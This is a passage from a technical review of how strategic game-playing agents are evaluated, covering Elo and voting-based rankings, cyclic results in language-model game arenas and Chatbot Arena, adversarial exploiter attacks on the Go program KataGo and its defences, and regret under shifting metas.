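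The disc rating also shows what kind of game the agents are playing. Each agent can be plotted as a point with coordinates u and v. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline cases, the game is one big cycle if the shape enclosing all the points contains the origin, and has no cycles if it doesn't. Larger tables usually need several such pairs, or components, and at most one of them can describe a transitive game. The largest component therefore shows whether the table is mainly transitive or mainly cyclic.

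*Multidimensional Elo*, from Balduzzi and colleagues, keeps the ordinary Elo rating and adds pairs of numbers to capture cycles. For the two AlphaGo versions and Zen, ordinary Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two pairings, and adding one pair of numbers corrected both. But a model with more numbers will generally fit a table of results among eight programs better, even if it predicts new matches no better.

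*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tested this by having each method predict the next result in records of real games. Ordinary Elo and its close relatives predicted better than multidimensional Elo on chess, Go, StarCraft, tennis, Scrabble and the board game Renju, even though the data didn't fit Elo's assumptions. Multidimensional Elo has to learn extra numbers for each player from the same results, and many players don't play enough games for it to do so. Bertrand and colleagues, who worked with tables of win rates, found that their method predicted results significantly better than Elo. So extra numbers probably help when each pair has played many games, as in a planned tournament between agents.

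Neither method produces a single ranking. In multidimensional Elo, adding copies of an agent still changes the ordinary ratings, and a second C would put B first here too.

### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election. Each task or match is a voter that ranks the agents, which avoids having to compare scores from different tasks. They compare nine voting methods, three of which show the main options:

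- *Copeland's method* counts how many opponents each agent beats, with half a point for a tie. A, B and C get one point each. With a second C, B gets 2 points, each C gets 1.5 and A gets 1.
- *Ranked pairs* accepts the most lopsided results first and skips any result that would complete a circle. It accepts A over B and B over C, then skips C over A, which gives the order A, B, C. A second C doesn't change this.
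- *Maximal lotteries* finds the equilibrium of a game in which the payoffs are wins minus losses. This gives the familiar 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7.

Maximal lotteries was the only one of the nine methods with three properties Lanctot and colleagues wanted. If one agent beats all the others, the method picks that agent. Adding copies of an agent doesn't affect the result. And if two separate sets of voters choose the same winner, so does the combined set. No method that always names a definite winner can have both the first and third properties.

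When every pair plays the same number of games, maximal lotteries is nearly the same as Nash averaging, so it also leaves A, B and C unranked. Lanctot and colleagues' iterative version also sorts the weaker agents into layers, as Nash clustering does.

Unequal schedules are a problem because the payoffs are counts of wins and losses. If A and B play 100 games, B and C play 100, and C and A play 1,000, C's narrow advantage over A becomes the largest margin in the table, and B's share rises from 14% to 62.5%. Testers can avoid this by dividing each margin by the number of games that pair played.

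| Method | Result for A, B and C | After adding a second C |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +47, 0, −47 | +18, +53, −35 for each C |
| Nash averaging | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 for each C |
| α-Rank, large α | 33% each | 20%, 40%, 20% for each C |
| Copeland | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1.5 for each C |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | A, B, then both Cs |
| Maximal lotteries | 3/7, 1/7, 3/7 | 3/7, 1/7, 3/14 for each C |

No ranking of three agents that beat each other in a circle can agree with every match. Among the methods that ignore copies, ranked pairs puts A above C by disregarding C's win over A, and the others leave the three agents unranked.

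### The case for Elo

Elo takes little computation, is easy to update after each game and is familiar to most readers. Hamilton and colleagues proved that even in an intransitive game, Elo settles at exactly one set of ratings, as long as the players and the matchmaking stay the same.

Elo also does well in practical tests. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared methods for choosing which agents and tasks to test next, and measured how quickly each method approached the correct ranking. They call Elo "a consistently reliable choice" despite its known flaws. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer voting-based method, did about as well on simulated data and significantly better on real Atari results.

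Elo is therefore a reasonable summary when the cyclic part is small and the field isn't full of near-copies. Even then, it can be wrong about particular matches. When the table includes the champion and the beginner, its cyclic share is only 17%, but Elo still wrongly makes A the favourite against C. That error may not matter for a leaderboard, but it does if the agent will play C.

### Language models at poker

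Game Arena, run by Google's data science platform Kaggle, has language models play games against each other. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report results for chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion. They chose the models in February 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the results are more useful for studying rankings than for choosing a model.

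Each pair of the ten models played 20,000 hands of poker. To reduce the effect of luck, the models played every series of deals twice, swapping cards and seats the second time. The official ranking uses the average profit per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets).

| Model | Profit per 100 hands | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +47 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +30 | 22 to 38 |
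| Grok 4 | +27 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +13 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +6 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 |

GPT-5.2 ranks first on any method, since it won more than half its matches against each of its nine rivals. The ranking below it depends on what counts as winning. Grok 4 came third in profit but had a winning record against only three of its nine rivals. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high profit to large wins in favourable match-ups. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the combined losses of the four losing models. A model's place in the table may therefore depend a lot on how much it won from one weak opponent, and entering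 a second copy of GPT-5 mini would probably have helped Grok 4.

GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. This may be because GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it had the chance to open the betting, while Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind 44% of the time when an opponent raised. Constant raising wins many small pots from a player who folds too often, but it loses to players who call or reraise more often.

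These results probably contain a cycle, which anyone can check in the published game records. GPT-5.2 can't be in one because it beat every other model, and o3 can't because it lost only to GPT-5.2. But GPT-5 mini beat both Gemini models and lost to the other seven, so there is a cycle if either Gemini model had a winning record against Grok 4, either Claude model, DeepSeek or Grok 4.1 Fast. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash might have beaten DeepSeek, which beat GPT-5 mini, which beat Gemini 3 Flash. If there is no such cycle, Gemini 3 Flash beat no model except perhaps Gemini 3 Pro. That would be odd for a model that made a profit, although Grok 4's results show that profit and match wins can differ widely.

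Such a cycle can also appear by chance. If a match is one block of 100 hands, each pair played 200 matches, and a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's 65% against Gemini 3 Pro is well outside the range of luck, but its 55% against Gemini 3 Flash could be luck. Another trio almost forms a cycle, with o3 winning 52% against Claude Opus, Opus winning 59% against Claude Sonnet, and Sonnet level with o3. A few more wins for Sonnet against o3 would have completed the cycle, and that could easily happen by chance.

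### No cycle in Werewolf

The Werewolf results show how cycles can disappear with more data. Eight models played 31,472 games, and the full results contain no cycle. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also drew random samples from these games. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while samples as large as the full data set averaged 0.05.

As there was no cycle, Elo, Copeland's method, ranked pairs and the official rating all gave the same order. The official rating uses the equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a model and a third picks the role that best separates them. Some neighbouring models were too close to rank confidently, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which had Elo ratings of 124 and 122.

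The rankings also differ between games. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth in poker, while GPT-5.2 came first in poker, third in Werewolf and fourth in chess. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plan to combine the games into one rating, which would hide these differences.

### Cycles in votes

The best-known rankings of language models come from votes rather than games. On Chatbot Arena, a person sees answers from two models and votes for the better one, and the site uses a version of Elo to rank the models from these votes. Votes can form a cycle even if no voter has circular preferences. Suppose one voter ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

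*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined early Arena votes for a selection of models. GPT-4 beat every other model, but the models didn't fit into a consistent overall order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for cyclic patterns in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Connecting 32 models without a loop takes 31 pairs, so the other 43 each add a loop in which a cycle could appear. According to the paper, pooling votes from different people and prompts can itself create cycles. Each pair also has only about 200 votes, too few to detect a 55% preference reliably.

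A much larger dataset suggests that the leaderboard order holds up well. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found a consistent error in the predicted margins. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied, perhaps because voters focus on the few details that differ. A correction roughly halved the error but hardly changed the leaderboard order. This supports using a single score to rank many models, but a company comparing its new version with the old one would do better to use the direct votes between them.

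Language models' choices can also be circular. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such cycles as a mixture of several consistent orderings, one of which applies each time the model answers. The cycles arise as in the three-voter example, except that all the orderings belong to one model.

Some reported cycles come from the choice of what to compare. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures as voters ranking the models, and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The six measures included accuracy, running time and length of output, and a subject counted if any three of them produced a cycle. There are 20 ways to choose three measures, and many trios of models to check for each, so the high figure is unsurprising. It shows that there may be no single best trade-off between accuracy,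 speed and length, but not that the models' abilities are circular.

Modelling cycles has so far brought small gains. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of human preferences with an ordinary score and a separate cyclic part. In the example the paper highlights, this model beat a score-only version by 1.23% on a standard test of such models. Either cycles are a small part of these preferences or they are hard to learn from the available data.

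### A different winner for each prompt

One model may be best at mathematics and another at writing, so a single ranking for all prompts can mislead even without cycles. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) addresses both this problem and cycles with a method called NashEval. The method uses past votes to estimate a payoff table for each prompt and predict the table's equilibrium, and the agents in that equilibrium are the winners for the prompt. It also corrects for each voter having seen only a few of the agents.

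The tests covered ten language models with 8,742 prompts and five driving programs in 256 settings. Three automated judges supplied the preferences. Each judge was consistent, so any cycles came from combining their preferences. The table shows exploitability, where lower is better.

| Method | Language models | Driving programs |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Separate scores for each prompt or setting, corrected | 0.395 | 0.099 |
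| Separate scores, uncorrected | 0.401 | 0.232 |
| One maximal lottery for everything | 0.423 | 0.105 |

For language models, accounting for the prompt mattered more than allowing for cycles, since even simple scores for each prompt did better than a single maximal lottery. NashEval's advantage there was small, and the best opponent could still win by a large margin. The paper's claim that NashEval beat every other method head to head conflicts with its own results, in which the uncorrected scores were slightly ahead on the language models. The driving results are stronger evidence that allowing for cycles helps, because NashEval's exploitability was a third lower than that of the best score-based method.

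### What to report

A report on an agent's strategic capability should include:

- **The full payoff table**, with the number of games for each pair. Readers can then calculate any rating they prefer and look up the opponents that matter to them. Game Arena goes further and publishes every game.
- **The opponent pool**, including how the testers chose it and which agents are versions of one another. Without this, readers can't tell whether a high average comes from skill or from a field full of convenient opponents.
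- **The cyclic share**, with any large cycles named. If it is high, a single ranking needs a warning next to it.
- **Error bars** on the match results, the ranking and the cyclic share. Resampling the games and repeating the whole analysis shows how often the order changes or a cycle disappears. For poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled whole blocks of 100 hands, because the models could learn from earlier hands in the same block.

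An Elo rating can go alongside these as a summary. The report also needs the result of a search for new opponents that beat the agent.

For A, B and C, this would take only a few lines. With 400 games per pair, the report would give C's win rate against A as 60%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 65%. The intervals for the other two pairs are even further from 50%, so a reader would know that the cycle is real and that A's 47-point lead over B doesn't make A a safe choice against C.

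## Searching for an opponent that beats the agent

A payoff table covers only the opponents that someone thought to include. In the StarCraft II comparison by Huang and colleagues, their copy of AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against one stored player. If that player had been missing from the table, the other results would not have revealed the weakness. A high rank is a fair guide to results against similar opponents, but a poor guide to results against an opponent that has studied the agent to find a way to beat it.

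Exploitability measures how bad that could get:

exploitability of an agent = (highest payoff any opponent can get against it) − (value of the game)

In the three-agent table, this value is 0.2 for A alone, because C can win 0.2 from A, and zero for the equilibrium mixture.

Exploitability is hard to measure because it depends on every possible opponent. A tester who had tried only B against A would have found no weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of about 10¹⁷² possible positions in Go, so nobody can calculate a best response to a Go program. Testers instead freeze the agent and train an exploiter against it, much as a league does during training. The exploiter's payoff is a lower bound on exploitability. If an exploiter wins 97% of its games and loses the rest, exploitability is at least 0.94, and a better exploiter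 might raise that bound.

### Setting up the search

The compute budget matters because anyone with enough compute can train a stronger player, which doesn't reveal any particular weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest measuring the least compute needed to train an opponent that reaches a given win rate, as a share of the compute used to train the agent. Repeating the agent's own training gives an opponent that wins about half its games, so a 50% win rate at 100% of the compute is unremarkable, but the same win rate at 5% shows that the agent has a weakness that takes little compute to exploit.

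Researchers also choose how much access the exploiter has to the agent. Wang and colleagues let their exploiter feed any position into the agent's neural network and read the output, but not inspect the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. A stricter test trains the exploiter against one program and then plays it against a different one.

An exploiter's starting point affects which weaknesses it finds. A randomly initialised exploiter isn't biased towards a known attack, but at first it loses nearly every game to a strong agent and so has little to learn from. Starting from an earlier successful exploiter is faster but may find only variations on the old attack. When Tseng and colleagues trained new exploiters for Go, the one that found a different kind of attack had started from an early, half-trained exploiter, but another run from the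 same starting point rediscovered the old kind.

### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to control more of the board. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues chose it, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

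The attack works like this:

1. Freeze KataGo and start the exploiter with a random network.
2. Have the two play each other, and train the exploiter only on its own moves, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
3. When the exploiter looks ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with an early, weaker version of KataGo. Each time the exploiter wins often enough, switch to a later version or give KataGo more search.

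The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It claimed one corner and scattered stones elsewhere until KataGo evaluated its own position as far ahead and passed. The exploiter then passed too, which ended the game, and it won under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with. This looks like a technicality. Wang and colleagues fixed it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the exploiter then lost all 1,000 test games.

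They ran the search again on the patched program, and the second exploiter found a much more serious flaw. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move. They link Elo ratings through other programs, which assumes that playing strength is transitive. The attack violates that assumption, but 4,096 visits is far above the estimated threshold. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

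The exploiter plays badly by normal standards. It places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The exploiter then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only a move before the capture. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189 with a move a person might find after a few months of playing Go.

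More search reduces KataGo's losing moves but does not eliminate them. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits. But the fully trained exploiter sets traps that take more search to detect. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

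KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network uses a rough local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that the method fails on rings. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* estimated that such a shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases. The mistake would then rarely lose a self-play game, since neither side has learned to exploit it.

### Other programs, and people

Without further training, the same exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are far below 97%, but the exploiter was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

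People adapted the attack much better. Finding the weakness took a computer thousands of days of processor time, but people could learn to exploit it from game records. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then, with no computer help, won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack against several more programs.

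Wang and colleagues let the public play the exploiter for a month, and over more than 2,300 games it ranked at about the level of a novice. One of the researchers, who was new to Go, also beat it. So the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, and ordinary amateurs beat the exploiter. The exploiter chose its moves as if its human opponents would play like KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, since the exploiter did badly even against some older versions of KataGo.

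This cycle is nearly as pure as rock-paper-scissors. If the amateur always loses to KataGo and always beats the exploiter, the cyclic part accounts for over 99% of the squared payoffs among the three. Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to become rare among very strong players, but this one includes KataGo, one of the strongest Go players ever. This may be because KataGo is further from perfect play than its results against people suggested. An ordinary sample of Go players would not have revealed the cycle, because nobody plays like the exploiter unless they are trying to beat a program.

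### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues studied three ways of protecting a Go program, and trained new exploiters against each.

To defend against the exploiter, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions containing a ring, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original exploiter then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained their exploiter further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also beat later versions this way. They also found the *gift attack*, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. An exploiter using it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits, though the attack worked less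 well against deeper search.

For the second defence, the researchers trained the defender and the exploiter in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, and then the exploiter trained against the improved defender. The final defender reliably beat all the earlier exploiters but lost most games to the newest one. It had also become weaker at normal Go, losing 66% of its games to the KataGo version it started from.

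The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and other leading programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods and gradually combine the results. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but the ring attack also beat it, so convolution can't fully explain the vulnerability.

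| Defended program | Exploiter's wins at 4,096 visits | Exploiter's wins at 65,536 visits | Exploiter's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier exploiter that the new one started from. The figure for the transformer program is 467% because it includes the old exploiter's training and the program's own training run was short. Adapting the old exploiter to the transformer program took only about 73% of that program's compute.

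The defences did help, since the undefended program lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. In the nine-round experiment, training the defenders also took only an eighteenth of the compute used to train the exploiters. But each defence mostly protected against the attacks in its training data, even though a person would find the new rings much like the old ones and just as easy to deal with.

The online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities: one or two bugs that more training could remove, or an endless supply of new ones. The results fall in between. Nearly all the reliable new attacks were versions of the ring, which points to one flaw that training doesn't fix in general, but the passing trick and the gift attack show that other flaws exist.

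With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. They suggest that methods such as PSRO might find attacks like the ring during training and teach the agent to withstand them. Nobody has published a test of this idea for Go at full strength.

### Exploiters against league-trained fighters

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, trained agents for Street Fighter II with five methods, including PSRO and a small version of AlphaStar's league. Both sides played the same character. For each method, they then froze the agent with the highest Elo rating and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving.

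| Training method | Elo (left / right side) | Exploiter's win rate (against left / right side) |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, at different learning speeds | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |

Li and colleagues define an agent's exploitability as the exploiter's win rate, so an unbeatable agent would score about 50%, not zero. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 94% win rate is an average payoff of 0.88.

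On the left side, the league agent's rating is 600 points above that of the agent from simple mutual training, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Yet exploiters beat the two agents almost equally often. Ratings against known opponents barely predicted here how an agent would do against an exploiter. People also found weaknesses, and could win fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks.

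This shows that a training method designed to find weaknesses can leave very large ones when it runs on a small scale. It doesn't show that leagues fail in general. These agents were far from superhuman, and the game's hardest built-in opponent ranked above most of them. The league had only four learning agents per side, and it had no human games to learn from, though the StarCraft II teams found such games essential.

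### What a failed search proves

When an exploiter doesn't win, the tester learns only that one procedure failed with one budget. The KataGo studies include several failed attempts to beat the agent that would have been misleading on their own.

The first exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo, so its true win rate was almost certainly below 0.3%. That bound applies only to the first exploiter. The next one won 95.7% of its games against the same patched program with 4,096 visits.

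In the nine-round experiment, the exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly, which made the defenders from those rounds look robust. The round-nine exploiter then beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier exploiters had got stuck in training. A separate exploiter, which they trained against the final defender for 1,401 processor-days, won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The round-nine exploiter won 59% under the same conditions.

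A failure to find an opponent that beats the agent is more convincing if the same procedure, with the same budget, finds the weakness in an agent already known to have one. Running the search several times from different starting points also helps. A report should give the search budget, the level of access to the agent and the number of runs, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

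Showing that exploitability is low requires a calculation that covers every possible opponent, which is feasible in some games. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated the best response to it exactly and found that even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. A person couldn't detect so small an edge in a lifetime of play. They trained the strategy with a form of regret minimisation that approaches the equilibrium, so the training aimed directly for low exploitability.

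Evidence for larger games is weaker. The Ataraxos match in Stratego, for example, tested only what one person could find in 20 games.

### Where Go programs stand in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. KataGo gave him a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Professionals had previously done very poorly against KataGo at this handicap, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), so winning the series was a real achievement. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the handicap, which makes the result easy to misread.

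Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. The match is therefore a good measure of KataGo's strength in ordinary play, where the best human still needs a head start, but not of its exploitability. The newest KataGo network in the attack studies dates from May 2024, so those studies don't show whether a new exploiter could still beat the 2026 version.

### Does a superhuman player have to be hard to exploit?

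One view is that the attacks don't make KataGo less superhuman. "Superhuman" normally means better than people who are playing to win at normal Go, and KataGo is far better by that standard. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses. The search could also play a frozen copy of KataGo as many times as needed, an advantage that no human champion's opponents have had. People tested this way might turn out to have strange blind spots too.

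The opposing view rests on how easy the mistakes are to avoid. Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in its games and consistently, deliberately do much better. KataGo fails this test, since an amateur can save the ring practically every time. People also learn from defeat, so a professional who lost to a ring would watch for it in the next game. The KataGo bot lost 14 of 15 games to the same person.

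The human-robust test makes things rather easy for the human, because an all-knowing observer picks the moment when the human takes over. Knowing that something is wrong at move 188 is a large part of finding the answer. But the amateur who beats the exploiter wins whole games without such a hint.

Much of the disagreement is about which opponents the agent will face. Suppose KataGo beats every ordinary player and loses 97% of its games to anyone using the ring attack. If 1% of its opponents know the attack, it wins 99% of its games and its rating hardly changes. If all of them do, it wins 3%. The first figure is relevant for a program that gives people practice games, while the second matters more when opponents have a strong reason to find a weakness and share it, as an enemy in war would.

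Keeping the program secret gives some protection, since the opponent's win rate fell from 97% to 6.1% and 3.5% against unfamiliar programs. However, a person who understood the idea behind the attack was still able to adapt it.

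## Testing whether an agent keeps up with a shifting meta

Wang and colleagues trained their exploiters against a frozen copy of KataGo. Outside a test, players move on to new strategies, and an agent may learn as it plays or its developers may retrain it. A payoff table made today won't show how quickly the agent recovers when its opponents change strategies next month.

### Playing safe or exploiting

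An agent can aim either to be hard to exploit whatever its opponents do or to profit from what they are doing now. In the three-agent table, the equilibrium mixture is safe but wins nothing from an opponent who always plays B, while A would win 0.6 per game. However, playing A risks losing 0.2 per game to an opponent who plays C.

How sure the agent needs to be depends on which strategy it wants to exploit. If the opponent plays B with probability p and otherwise C, then A earns 0.6p − 0.2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 25%. Exploiting A is riskier because the counter to it, C, wins only 0.2 from A and loses 0.6 to B. If the opponent might be playing B instead, the agent should be more than 75% sure that it is facing A before leaving the safe mixture.

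### What a lag costs

Suppose the meta rotates from B to A to C and back to B. Each phase lasts T rounds, during which all opponents play the same strategy. The table shows what an agent earns if it always plays the best response to the current phase, the previous phase, or the phase before that.

| Phase | No lag | One phase late | Two phases late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents play B** | plays A: 0.6 | plays B: 0 | plays C: −0.6 |
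| **Opponents play A** | plays C: 0.2 | plays A: 0 | plays B: −0.6 |
| **Opponents play C** | plays B: 0.6 | plays C: 0 | plays A: −0.2 |
| **Average** | 0.467 | 0 | −0.467 |

An agent that is one phase late ends up playing the same strategy as everyone else, so it breaks even. An agent that is two phases late always plays the strategy that the current favourite beats. For an adaptation lag of L rounds, up to two phases, the average is

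average payoff = 0.467 × (1 − L / T)

The equilibrium mixture scores zero in every phase, so adapting helps only if the agent responds faster than the meta shifts. A slower agent would do better to keep playing the mixture. If phases last 30 days, an agent that needs 10 days to respond averages 0.311, and one that needs 45 days averages −0.233.

Real metas are less uniform. If 80% of opponents play the favourite and 10% play each of the others, all these averages shrink by 30%, but the break-even lag is still one phase. The formula also assumes that the agent only reacts, whereas an agent that has learned the order of the rotation could prepare its next answer before the meta shifts.

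### Regret

An average of zero may be good or bad, depending on what the agent could have earned. *Regret* measures the difference:

regret = (total payoff of a comparison strategy) − (total payoff of the agent)

Regret is how much more an alternative strategy would have scored than the agent did, against the moves the opponents actually made. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes several versions. *External regret* compares the agent with the single strategy that would have done best over the whole match. *k-switching regret* divides the match into k stretches and compares the agent with the best strategy for each. A stronger guarantee limits regret over every interval, so a good start can't make up for a bad stretch later.

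Over a full rotation of the meta, the best fixed strategy is A, which averages 0.133. The best changing strategy averages 0.467.

| Agent | Average payoff | Regret against best fixed strategy | Regret against best changing strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts at once | 0.467 | −0.333 | 0 |
| Always plays A | 0.133 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 0 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| One phase late | 0 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
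| Two phases late | −0.467 | 0.6 | 0.933 |

External regret alone would be too weak a test here, because an agent that always plays A has zero regret. An adapting agent beats it only if its lag is below 5/7 of a phase. However, A is the best fixed choice only in hindsight, and it would lose steadily if the meta settled on C.

Regret is a weaker measure when opponents adapt to the particular agent they face. It is calculated as if they would have made the same moves whatever the agent did, but an opponent who saw A in every round would soon have switched to C.

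### The rock-paper-scissors competitions

Hennes and colleagues used 43 rock-paper-scissors programs as test opponents, all from two competitions that Darse Billings, a games researcher, ran in the early 2000s. In each 1,000-throw match, a program had access to all the throws so far but not to its opponent's name.

Iocaine Powder, which Dan Egnor wrote, won the first. It works like this:

1. Predict the opponent's next throw in several ways, such as by counting its past throws or finding earlier moments in the match that look like the present one.
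2. Turn each prediction into six strategies. One plays the throw that beats the prediction, and others allow for an opponent who expects that and tries to counter it.
3. Play whichever strategy would have done best so far.

Greenberg, the second winner, extended this with more predictors. Its average margin (wins minus losses) is +288 per match against the pool, and it loses by about 4 to its hardest opponent. Iocaine Powder averages +255 and loses by at most 5. A program can therefore exploit others in this pool heavily without losing badly to any of them.

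A program's worst result within the pool shows only roughly how safe it is from exploitation. Lanctot and colleagues also trained reinforcement learning agents against each program separately. The best of these exploiters won an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the best opponent already in the pool.

They also tested how well skill carries over to new opponents. A neural network trained against the whole pool averaged 220 points. When they trained it on 33 programs and tested it on the other ten, it averaged only 120 to 130 across 50 such splits. Nearly half of its score therefore came from having trained against the same opponents it was tested on. Training it to identify which program it was facing added 11 to 16 points.

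An agent can also score well on average even if its ability to adapt is limited. Hennes and colleagues had Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, predict each opponent's next throw. It averaged +193, but six very predictable programs, including one that always plays rock, supplied 69% of the total. It lost on average to 18 of the 43 programs, including both competition winners. Some of these losses were small enough to be luck, since one was to a program that plays at random. Gemma 3 could find a simple pattern, but it didn't keep up with programs that were modelling it.

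### Do language models learn during a match?

A language model can adapt without changing its parameters, because the prompt contains the moves so far. This ability has improved quickly. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, from August 2025, reports that an agent built on GPT-4o struggled against a program that copied the player's previous throw, a pattern people exploit easily.

In a similar test, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people in games of 300 throws against 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, and others looked for patterns in the player's own throws. The most advanced newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, won more often than people did.

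In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) varied how many steps ahead the opponent reasoned. GPT-5 outscored people at all three levels. Its average payoff per throw rose by 0.06 with each extra level, while people's fell by 0.03 and a DeepSeek model's fell by 0.23. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because each person met all three opponents in turn and may have carried over habits from the previous one, while each copy of a model met only one.

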